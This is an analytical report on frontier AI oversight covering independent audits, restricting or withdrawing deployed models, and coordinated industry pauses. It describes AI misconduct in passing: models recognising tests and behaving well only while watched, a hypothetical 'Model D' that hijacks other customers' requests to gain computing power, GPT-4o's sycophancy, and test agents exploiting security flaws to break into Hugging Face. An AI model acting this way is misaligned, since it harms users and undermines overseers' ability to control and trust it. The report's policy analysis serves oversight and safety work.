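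### Who decides whether an audit is needed

Developers see a more limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says in its 2025 report on outside assessment that developers should use such assessments where appropriate. Brundage and colleagues count the Forum's work on best practices as progress, but their proposal would leave developers much less discretion.

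The Forum's position has some merit. A minor update to a weak model doesn't need a million-dollar audit, and every outsider with access is a security risk. Brundage and colleagues accept both points, which is partly why they propose several levels of audit. But if each developer decides what is appropriate, the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to ask for an audit, and the careful ones bear costs that their competitors avoid. A rule that ties the level of audit to a model's capabilities would keep the flexibility and remove most of that problem. Illinois has decided to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

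### How audits fail

An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a conflict of interest. Homewood and colleagues advise companies not to use a reviewer that also sells them consulting or model evaluations. Brundage and colleagues add that fees should never depend on the audit's result, that lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and that people should wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

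They also want auditors to avoid depending on one client. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor needs at least seven clients to keep each within 15%, and at least ten to keep each within 10%. A firm that audited only frontier developers would struggle to find that many in such a small industry. It could take on other work, or someone other than the developers could pay for the audits. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on new payment models by the end of 2026.

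Box-ticking is harder to prevent because it can look like a rigorous audit. Companies improve whatever the auditor measures, even if the underlying risk stays the same. Auditors could counter this by choosing their own methods, changing the scope when something looks wrong and attacking the safeguards as a criminal would. Homewood and colleagues also want companies to replace optional clauses with conditions that trigger a specific action. Anthropic, for instance, could rewrite its "may" clause to specify which test results require it to consult outside experts again before a final decision.

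A shortage of auditors could undermine these audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors at several levels and training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. They also suggest protecting auditors who follow good practice from some lawsuits, since a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems. AI can do some of the reading, as it did for METR, but somebody has to check its work. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so more auditors would not be enough without better methods.

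The lack of an agreed standard is probably the most serious problem for compliance reviews. If every company writes its own framework, two companies can both pass review while accepting very different risks, and a company can make its own review easier by weakening its promises. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It would set auditing standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly.

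Such a body could make audits more consistent, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk a developer may accept. Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws generally require companies to have safety policies but specify little about what the policies must achieve. Until that changes, a compliance review should always come with an adequacy review, or at least with a clear warning that it does not cover the framework's adequacy.

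### Audits carried out by late 2026

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to outside compliance reviews. Neither seems to have published the results of one by late 2026. Anthropic holds outside certification for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, but this doesn't cover whether it follows its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Other outside assessments have addressed different questions. Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report to be among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of them work at METR, so their judgment is not entirely independent. The review examined whether Anthropic's argument about risk was sound, not whether the company had followed its framework. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work for the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested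 each other's models, but as competitors they are not independent auditors.

METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's report on automated research came closer to a compliance review, because METR considered whether the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. A full compliance review would also consider whether the company then did what its framework requires.

METR's separate assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research may have come closest so far to the access of an AAL-2 audit, since METR's embedded staff could see much of what employees see. But it covered a single subject, whereas an AAL-2 audit would examine the company's practices more broadly.

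## Restricting or withdrawing a model after release

A developer may learn that a model is dangerous only after thousands of customers have started using it. *Deployment corrections*, published in September 2023 by O'Brien and colleagues at IAPS, describes what the developer could do then, from blocking one user to withdrawing the model completely. It also sets out a four-stage process for preparing and applying these corrections.

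IAPS developed the framework but borrowed a good deal from other work. The list of corrections draws heavily on an appendix by Shevlane and colleagues, and the four stages are based on a 2012 NIST guide to computer security incidents. The definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk come from papers led by GovAI researchers. An appendix on cloud providers relies on unpublished work by Lennart Heim, then a GovAI research fellow. Several other GovAI researchers commented on the paper.

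### Why tests before release miss risks

Tests miss some dangers that are already present at release. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses to test them all, and some problems arise only when it interacts with other software or when attackers have a real target. Current models can also often recognise a test, and a model that does so might behave well only until the test ends. Other harms take time to develop.

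Other dangers appear later because people find ways to get more out of the model. Researchers discover better prompting methods, customers connect the model to new tools, and the developer releases updates that may get less testing than the original. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company keeps the same model that passed its tests and only raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. Software that runs the model as an agent used to stall a few minutes into each hour. With the higher limit, it becomes practical and popular, and somebody uses it to destabilise the government of a small country.

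### Five groups of corrections

O'Brien and colleagues sort the corrections by what they restrict. The last column gives an example of when each might be suitable:

| Group | Examples | When it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block certain accounts, or allow only approved ones | A known person or group is misusing the model |
| Frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of applications | Somebody is mass-producing disinformation |
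| Capabilities or features | Filter outputs, withdraw fine-tuning, shorten the text the model can process, limit what it does unprompted | The model gives out designs for pathogens |
| Use cases | Ban high-stakes applications, cut the model off from the web and other tools | The model proves unreliable in critical infrastructure |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, disconnect its power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | The cause is unknown, or narrower corrections have failed |

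A developer can combine these measures, for example by letting approved auditors fine-tune a model while withdrawing that feature from everyone else. Narrow corrections harm fewer customers, so a company can apply them earlier and on weaker evidence, but they depend more on diagnosing the problem correctly. Blocking an account achieves little if the attacker has ten others. Training a model to refuse requests for pathogen designs only steers it away from producing them, so a new jailbreak might get it to do so again.

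### The four stages

The company should make most of the hard decisions in the preparation stage, because it will have little time later. It lists the threats it can foresee, sets a trigger for each and writes down the response. For biological weapons, the trigger might be clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would then call an emergency meeting, limit the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous model until it had fixed the problem.

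The paper leaves open who should have the authority to restrict a model, but it recommends giving the whole process one clear owner, such as a security operations centre (a security team that usually works around the clock). The company also has to decide which corrections to automate. Automation makes sense where a person would be too slow. For example, a filter has to block a pathogen design before it reaches the user.

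For decisions that people make, the paper suggests considering something like the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to pause production. Spreading authority this widely makes a company less likely to ignore a danger, but it also makes it more likely that somebody will interrupt a service without good reason.

During monitoring and analysis, the company repeats its capability evaluations, scans inputs and outputs, and collects reports from users, outside researchers and the news. Analysts separate real incidents from false alarms and harmless events such as authorised security tests. A serious case might go from an analyst to the head of the centre and then to the chief information security officer.

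In the execution stage, the company alerts the relevant government bodies and other developers, judges how severe the incident is, contains it and then fixes the cause. Disabling the account of someone who is designing a pathogen contains the incident, unless that person has already circulated the design. Even then, restricting access could prevent a repeat. Fixing the cause means changing the model or its safeguards, which can take much longer.

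Developers should notify safety-critical customers first, so they can switch to a replacement agreed in advance, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. An email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. Some customers may be due a refund or credit.

During recovery and follow-up, the company first decides whether to restore the model at all. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restoring any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, and want outsiders to help test the fix. The company then reviews what caused the incident and why its list of threats didn't include it.

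### A shutdown step by step

In another of the paper's three scenarios, it has been a week since a company released "Model D", which has internet access. A user has asked one copy of the model to develop a universal antiviral drug. That copy works out that it needs more computing power, so it intercepts other customers' requests and replaces them with parts of its own problem.

| Time | What the company knows | Decision |
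|---|---|---|
| From 1 a.m. | About 15% of responses have nothing to do with the request, rising to 30% over the next hour, and users are complaining | When users mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, software cuts off everyone except approved essential customers |
| By 5 a.m. | Those customers still get irrelevant responses, all about biological data that they never asked about | The head of the security team shuts the model down |
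| Later | Tests show that the model itself hijacked the requests | The company keeps the model offline, cancels its planned fine-tuning and does not bring back earlier models until it has checked them for the same behaviour |

The security officer and the chief executive are asleep at 5 a.m. The team can stop the model without first waking them only because the company's written plan allows it when the risk is high and the cause is unknown.

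The exact definition of the trigger makes a large difference. Only a tenth of the irrelevant responses reach a person who could complain, because software handles the rest. If the 3% limit applies to all responses, then even if every affected person complains, complaints reach only 1.5% in the first hour and reach the limit only when the fault has spread to 30% of responses. If the limit applies only to responses that people see, and the fault affects those at the same rate, complaints could reach 15% in the first hour. The scenario does not specify which responses the limit covers, but a real plan would have to.

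The scenario also omits any replacement for the model that essential customers lose at 5 a.m., although the paper advises contacting these customers immediately.

### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. This was far less serious than the catastrophes the IAPS paper is about, but OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raised mental health concerns. ChatGPT had about 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

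OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the fault got through the release process. No test in that process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the standard test results looked good and people in a small trial liked it.

OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem but did not remove it. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours, starting with free users (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints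 about tone*, 2025).

OpenAI made its first correction about three days after the rollout began and finished after about five. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta its Galactica model in three days, but neither had been available long enough for many customers to depend on it.

In the paper's terms, OpenAI withdrew one version of the model and used an earlier one as the fallback. Starting with a fast, partial fix was sensible because the complete fix was slow. If the model had been helping users design pathogens, 24 hours would have been far too long, and OpenAI would have needed to block the outputs or suspend access in the meantime.

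The framework might not have helped OpenAI find the fault sooner. The complaint trigger in the Model D scenario works because users dislike irrelevant answers, but many people like flattery. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem, so an alarm based on the same ratings could easily have failed to go off. Public criticism was a better signal. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model endorsed even delusions and destructive ideas.

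The framework would probably have been more useful for deciding what to do. A threshold agreed in advance could have shortened the weekend spent monitoring the model, and a rehearsed rollback might have taken less than a day. Giving testers the power to stop a release could have prevented the incident. OpenAI later promised a similar measure, blocking launches over behavioural problems even when metrics looked good.

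OpenAI also handled the follow-up well, after a poor start. It had not announced the update proactively, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called its first explanation "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's fuller review of 2 May to a good report on a service outage.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government's June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was, in the paper's terms, a limit on users. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and had to comply at once. The limit on foreign nationals became a withdrawal for everyone because a developer can restrict only the groups it can identify. A plan to block particular users must therefore have identity checks in place before an emergency.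 These checks are harder to carry out when people use a model through another company's product.

The rest of the response was closer to the framework. Anthropic's other models stayed available as a fallback. The company trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it said the classifier would also wrongly flag routine coding requests more often. Government researchers tested the new safeguards. Mythos 5 returned to a set of approved US organisations on 26 June, several days before Fable 5 returned for everyone.

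The withdrawal may have been an overreaction. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders can't assess its reasons.

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a process that would make decisions to restrict or withdraw a model easier to judge. In the first six hours, the developer preserves logs and model versions before anyone settles on an explanation. An independent evaluator then checks the developer's account. Officials decide whether to halt access, with a written record of who decided, when and on what basis. Xiyue presents this as an early proposal meant to attract criticism. An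 evaluator might struggle to reach a view so fast, but keeping the written record would take little effort.

### What discourages companies from acting

Customers' dependence on a model is probably the biggest obstacle to restricting or withdrawing it. Once businesses have built products on a model, withdrawing it breaks those products, and in some industries people could die as a result. The developer loses revenue, some customers move to a competitor, and others may sue if their contract did not allow for a withdrawal. Holding a model back before release does much less harm. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could come to rely on it (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

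Competition makes the problem worse. If a company withdraws a model while its competitors keep selling similar ones, it loses business and the danger remains. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that competitive pressure will lead companies to play down risks before release and rely too heavily on fixing them afterwards.

False alarms are a problem even for a company that wants to act. Suppose 10 out of 10 million conversations a day are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations will produce about 10,000 false alarms a day and nine correct alerts. Analysts who see that many false alarms will start to ignore them. The paper suggests that mild corrections, such as filtering an output, should be easy to trigger, and that shutdown should require much stronger evidence.

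Its main remedy for dependence is to agree on fallback systems with customers in advance, especially in safety-critical fields. This is good advice, but an earlier model used as a fallback may share the fault, as the company in the Model D scenario feared. Some customers will also neglect their backups, even when their contracts require them.

Contracts should state that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model, and should exempt emergencies from any guarantee of service. A guarantee that a service will work 99.9% of the time allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Without an exemption, a developer would be under pressure to bring back a dangerous model early. These clauses protect the developer from legal claims but don't help customers whose products have stopped working.

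Only collective measures can address competition from rival developers. The paper suggests common standards, rapid warnings between companies, and penalties for developers that fail to withdraw a dangerous model. It also mentions a mutual insurance club, like those of shipowners, that would cover some of a member's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The club would need rules to stop careless companies from passing their costs on to careful ones.

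Companies have made some progress on warning each other about risks. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement from March 2025 under which the Forum's members share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members may use this information to improve their incident response plans. But the agreement, as described, does not require a company that receives a warning from a rival to restrict its own model.

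### Models that nobody can recall

None of the five groups of corrections works reliably on an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from the framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Corrections are also unreliable when weights have been stolen. A developer that gives a business partner a copy of a model needs a contract requiring the partner to apply any correction too.

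Cloud companies could help to trace a harmful service and shut it down, even if the model's developer has no control over it. This is because running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, which most operators rent. Cloud companies could not stop someone who runs a copy on their own hardware.

Open weights can also make a closed model harder to protect. In the paper's remaining scenario, criminals use a leaked model to write attacks that get past a stronger closed model's filters. The closed model's developer considers limiting access to trusted customers, but concludes that attackers could hack into their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. It can restore the closed model after improving the filters, but the leaked model stays in circulation.

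### The plans developers have published

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign of an emergency response plan at any lab, but developers have since disclosed parts of theirs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected some of these disclosures in *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic made further commitments when it restored access to Fable 5.

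| Developer | What it has disclosed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Formal plans, including protocols for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for escalation, response leads and staff on call | The description gives neither the thresholds nor who may withdraw a model |
| Google DeepMind | A response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, which may include pausing deployment | The Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents |
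| Anthropic | A draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, immediate action on the worst ones, and a team being set up to monitor reports around the clock | The scale does not cover faults in the model's own behaviour |

Anthropic's disclosure is the most specific about when to act. Anthropic is drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale has four measures: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique that led to the June order would score low on the first measure. The scale would not have helped with GPT-4o's sycophancy or Model D, because neither case involved a jailbreak.

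OpenAI's description better explains how a response is organised, since it names the roles and includes legal, communications and policy staff as well as engineers. Google DeepMind's plan depends on what a model can do, so it is less clear how the company would handle a model that stays below every capability threshold but starts to misbehave in use. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute credited the Chinese developer Z.ai with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents, and advised Meta to make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable.

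None of these descriptions has a numerical trigger like the 3% limit in the Model D scenario. Keeping some numbers private is reasonable, since an attacker who knew a threshold could stay just below it. But a company could still publish who has the authority to withdraw a model, how quickly they can do it and when they last practised.

The Frontier Model Forum also recommends preparing written plans and testing how staff escalate a problem. It warns that a duty to report incidents, which some laws now impose with deadlines, does not by itself enable anyone to respond to them.

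OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the advice about escalation. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, months after describing its formal plans, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models in internal tests were exploiting security flaws. In its technical report on the resulting break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was centralising and strengthening its incident response. These models were not on public release, but a developer could miss or fail to act on a warning about a released model in the same way. Drills should therefore sometimes begin with an ambiguous signal that staff have to notice and pass on, instead of a confirmed emergency.

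## Pausing development together with competitors

Under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, a developer can still continue work on its own model after a rival tells it about a danger. In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a stricter arrangement called coordinated pausing. Under their proposal, when one frontier developer finds a sufficiently dangerous capability, all of them stop related work until somebody has studied it and put safeguards in place.

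### From a failed test to a joint halt

The scheme has five steps:

1. **Evaluate.** Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. **Pause alone.** If a model fails, its developer stops work on that model and on similar ones.
3. **Pause together.** Other developers learn of the result and stop work on their own similar models.
4. **Investigate.** The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
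5. **Resume.** Work restarts when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

A pause covers four activities:

- development, including fine-tuning and any training runs planned for later
- deployment
- access to similar models that customers already use
- publication of related research

Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether developers should also stop the related research. They wanted pauses to be rare. Under coordinated pausing, developers stop only after a model fails its tests, whereas the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 had called for every lab to halt large training runs for six months, regardless of test results.

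Alaga and Schuett argue for pausing training even when the developer is keeping the model to itself, because more training would probably make the model more dangerous, and someone could steal it or staff could use it before release. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 supports this concern, since the OpenAI models responsible were not publicly available. Alaga and Schuett also expect safety research to be especially useful during a pause, because researchers would have a dangerous model to study instead of a toy one. They admit that no empirical evidence supports these benefits yet.

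### Four ways to organise a pause

The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in how hard it is to cheat:

| Version | Who can defect | Who would know | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing under public pressure | Any developer | Often only its own staff, unless someone blows the whistle | Bad publicity |
| Pausing agreement between developers | Any signatory, by breaking the contract, and anyone who never signed | The other signatories, if they find out | Contractual penalties and a damaged reputation |
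| Shared auditor | The same | The auditor, at least for models it can test | The same, but with a higher chance of detection |
| Legal duty | Anyone willing to break the law, and anyone outside its reach | A regulator with powers to investigate | Fines |

Voluntary pausing is closest to existing practice. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy models above a certain level of risk, and there too each company was left to apply its own threshold. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions. They think a shared auditor comes close to the "sweet spot" between desirable and feasible, and that the law should eventually require pauses.

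An auditor also has to know that the model it tested is the one in use. The GPT-4 that outsiders tested in 2023 differed from the version OpenAI released. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing the tested and deployed models' answers to a secret set of questions, or having the cloud company check a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short code computed from the weights, and it changes if they change. Neither method would reveal a model that the developer had trained in secret.

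### When pausing alone does not pay

An example with invented numbers shows why a company might want a pause but refuse to start one. Companies A and B have similar models, and A's has just failed a test. If both launch, each earns $10 billion over the next year. If only one launches, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $4 billion. If both pause, each earns $8 billion from older products. Each launch also creates a risk of disaster, which costs each company $3 billion on average through lawsuits, new restrictions and lost trust.

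| Result in billions of dollars | B pauses | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 8, B 8 | A 1, B 11 |
| **A launches** | A 11, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

If B pauses, A gets $11 billion by launching and $8 billion by pausing. If B launches, A gets $4 billion by launching and $1 billion by pausing. A therefore gets $3 billion more by launching whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both launch and get $4 billion each, although each would have gotten $8 billion if both had paused.

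Whether companies need an agreement to pause depends on the size of the danger. Let *r* be the average loss that each launch causes to each company, which was 3 in the example. A company then gains 6 − *r* by launching instead of pausing, and both companies prefer a joint pause to a joint launch if 8 is more than 10 − 2*r*, which is true when *r* is above 1. If *r* is above 6, each company pauses without an agreement. Between 1 and 6, both want a joint pause but neither will pause alone. Below 1, neither wants a pause. But *r* leaves out harm to everyone else, so the public might still need one. Only a legal duty would help then, because the companies would have no reason to sign a contract.

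With *r* at 3, a company will pause if the expected penalty for launching is more than $3 billion. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost:

| Version | Chance of getting caught | Cost if caught | Expected penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 20% | $5 billion | $1 billion | Launch |
| Agreement | 40% | $5 billion | $2 billion | Launch |
| Shared auditor | 90% | $5 billion | $4.5 billion | Pause |
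| Legal duty | 90% | $10 billion | $9 billion | Pause |

In this example the auditor succeeds just by making cheating easier to detect, without raising the penalty. But if the contract capped the penalty at $3 billion, the expected penalty would be $2.7 billion, and the company would do better to launch and risk it. Alaga and Schuett recognise this problem and suggest large penalties tied to revenue.

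Every version of a coordinated pause could fail if launching alone were more profitable. If a company that launched alone earned $24 billion instead of $14 billion, breaking the pause while its rival kept to it would be worth $13 billion, more than the expected fine. This is a serious weakness because the most capable models are likely to be both the most dangerous and the most valuable.

### What the paper leaves undefined

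Alaga and Schuett do not specify the threshold at which a model "fails" its evaluations. If it is too low, constant pauses will drive companies out of the scheme, and if it is too high, a dangerous model will never trigger a pause.

The paper doesn't define "similar" models either. It mentions architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria, but a model built quite differently might have the same dangerous ability. Judging similarity by ability would avoid that problem, but every developer would then have to run the same tests. Companies also keep most of their models' specifications secret, and sharing them with competitors creates legal risks, so an auditor or regulator would probably have to make the comparison.

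The term "related" research is just as unclear. If developers may keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, they could apply all the improvements at once when it ends, and their models' abilities would jump. Some safety research also increases abilities. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it both better behaved and more useful. The paper suggests limiting the computing power and data available for safety work during a pause.

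Companies could exploit these gaps. A leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and a company that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett rely on transparent tests and whistleblowers to expose such abuse, but neither helps much when honest experts disagree about the threshold.

"Coordinated Pausing" argued that pauses would be too short for Chinese companies to catch up, that US export controls would limit those companies' access to chips, and that fear of the Communist Party gave them less reason to build frontier models. This argument is now much less convincing. By December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best public closed models. American companies could lose their lead during a longer pause unless Chinese developers joined it.

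### Doubts about a shared auditor

A writer on corporate governance who responded to the paper admired it but doubted that the industry would ever have a single auditor. The writer argued that auditing is profitable, so more firms would enter the market and developers would look for a respectable but lenient one, which could lead auditors into their own race to the bottom. The writer also expected developers to sue any auditor that stopped a launch, as happens in finance, which would discourage auditors from ordering pauses.

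The prediction that there would be several auditors looks right so far, as Anthropic and OpenAI each use more than one outside evaluator. Alaga and Schuett allowed for this with a variation in which every developer pauses if a model fails any auditor's test. A developer would then have to pause when a rival's model failed a strict auditor's test, but it could still choose a lenient auditor for its own models. Common standards and accreditation, which Brundage and colleagues propose for audits in general, would help more.

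The same writer pointed out that voluntary pauses and pausing agreements would miss confidential deals in which a developer supplies a model to one large client, because neither the public nor competitors would know about them. The writer also expected companies to quietly drop contractual penalties when they disagreed about the terms. An industry body that could suspend members seemed more promising. Alaga and Schuett had similarly suggested making a commitment to pause a condition of membership in the Frontier Model Forum.

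### Why antitrust law is an obstacle

Competitors that agree to stop making a product are normally acting as a cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, analyses coordinated pausing under Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. But they usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them.

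The versions differ greatly in their exposure:

| Version | Legal risk in Felstead's analysis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Low | Each company decides alone, so there is no agreement |
| Agreement | Highest | Competitors promise each other to limit supply |
| Shared auditor | Intermediate | Each contract is with the auditor, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Legal duty | Largely none | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

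Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suspected that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem. Felstead considers such contracts easier to defend but not safe. The features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement.

Pausing for safety reasons may not protect developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by tests, given how catastrophic the risks are. But a company would still risk years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if the federal government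 does not sue.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could reduce the antitrust risk by committing to pause independently, passing warnings through an auditor, and not sharing commercial secrets or punishing companies that stay out. They also mention Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies that cooperate under that law. Felstead wants the government to explain when it would judge a pause by the rule of reason, and thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds. The US antitrust agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

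### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's original safety framework committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
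- Government action on AI safety had been slow.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Alaga and Schuett had left this ambiguity open, and two and a half years of testing had not resolved it. This is a problem for any scheme that depends on a clear trigger.

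Anthropic's main argument resembles the two-company example. If one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations:

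- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

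Under the policy, Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The promise to match competitors commits Anthropic to a conditional pause without a contract, so it should carry less antitrust risk than an agreement. But one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, and Anthropic judges the evidence itself.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund (who had co-written the pausing paper under the name Schuett) of GovAI worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought Anthropic's reasoning implied that it should campaign harder for regulation. On balance, though, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They were less worried than others about losing the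 promise, because they had already thought a pause unlikely and because an escape clause had always let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones.

One commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* read the old policy differently. The commenter quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said the company would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read this as conditional on others delaying too. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding.

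The change in the default may matter more than the wording. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed evidence that competitors were careless before it could relax its safeguards. Now it must delay only if it has evidence that they are careful or far behind. Good evidence about competitors is scarce, and when it is missing, the new policy lets Anthropic proceed where the old one favoured caution.

### Anthropic's proposal for a verified pause

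In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discussed pausing again, this time across the whole industry. The essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point, but Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Favaro and Clark argue that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

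Anthropic said it would expect to slow or stop development for a time if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Under its conditions, well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check on each other. Someone would also have to settle what starts and ends the pause and who decides.

Verification is the hardest part, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The essay notes that countries have verified arms control treaties before, but that it took decades to build the systems and the trust. The 90% chance of detection in the worked example would therefore be optimistic for an international pause.

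Anthropic's proposal is broader and vaguer than Alaga and Schuett's. Their pause starts when a model fails a test and covers similar models, while Anthropic's could cover the whole frontier and has no trigger yet. Alaga and Schuett thanked Clark and Holden Karnofsky for feedback in 2023, and Karnofsky later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Both men therefore knew of the scheme, but this does not establish that it shaped either document.

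Critics questioned Anthropic's motives in calling for a pause. Scientific American noted that the call came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. It also quoted Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also remarked on the timing. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed the premise that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful autonomous system.

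The timing is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't affect whether a verified pause would work. A better objection is that the offer requires nothing of Anthropic until someone builds the verification system, so the main thing to watch is whether Anthropic keeps its promise to help build one.

### The fight over an exemption

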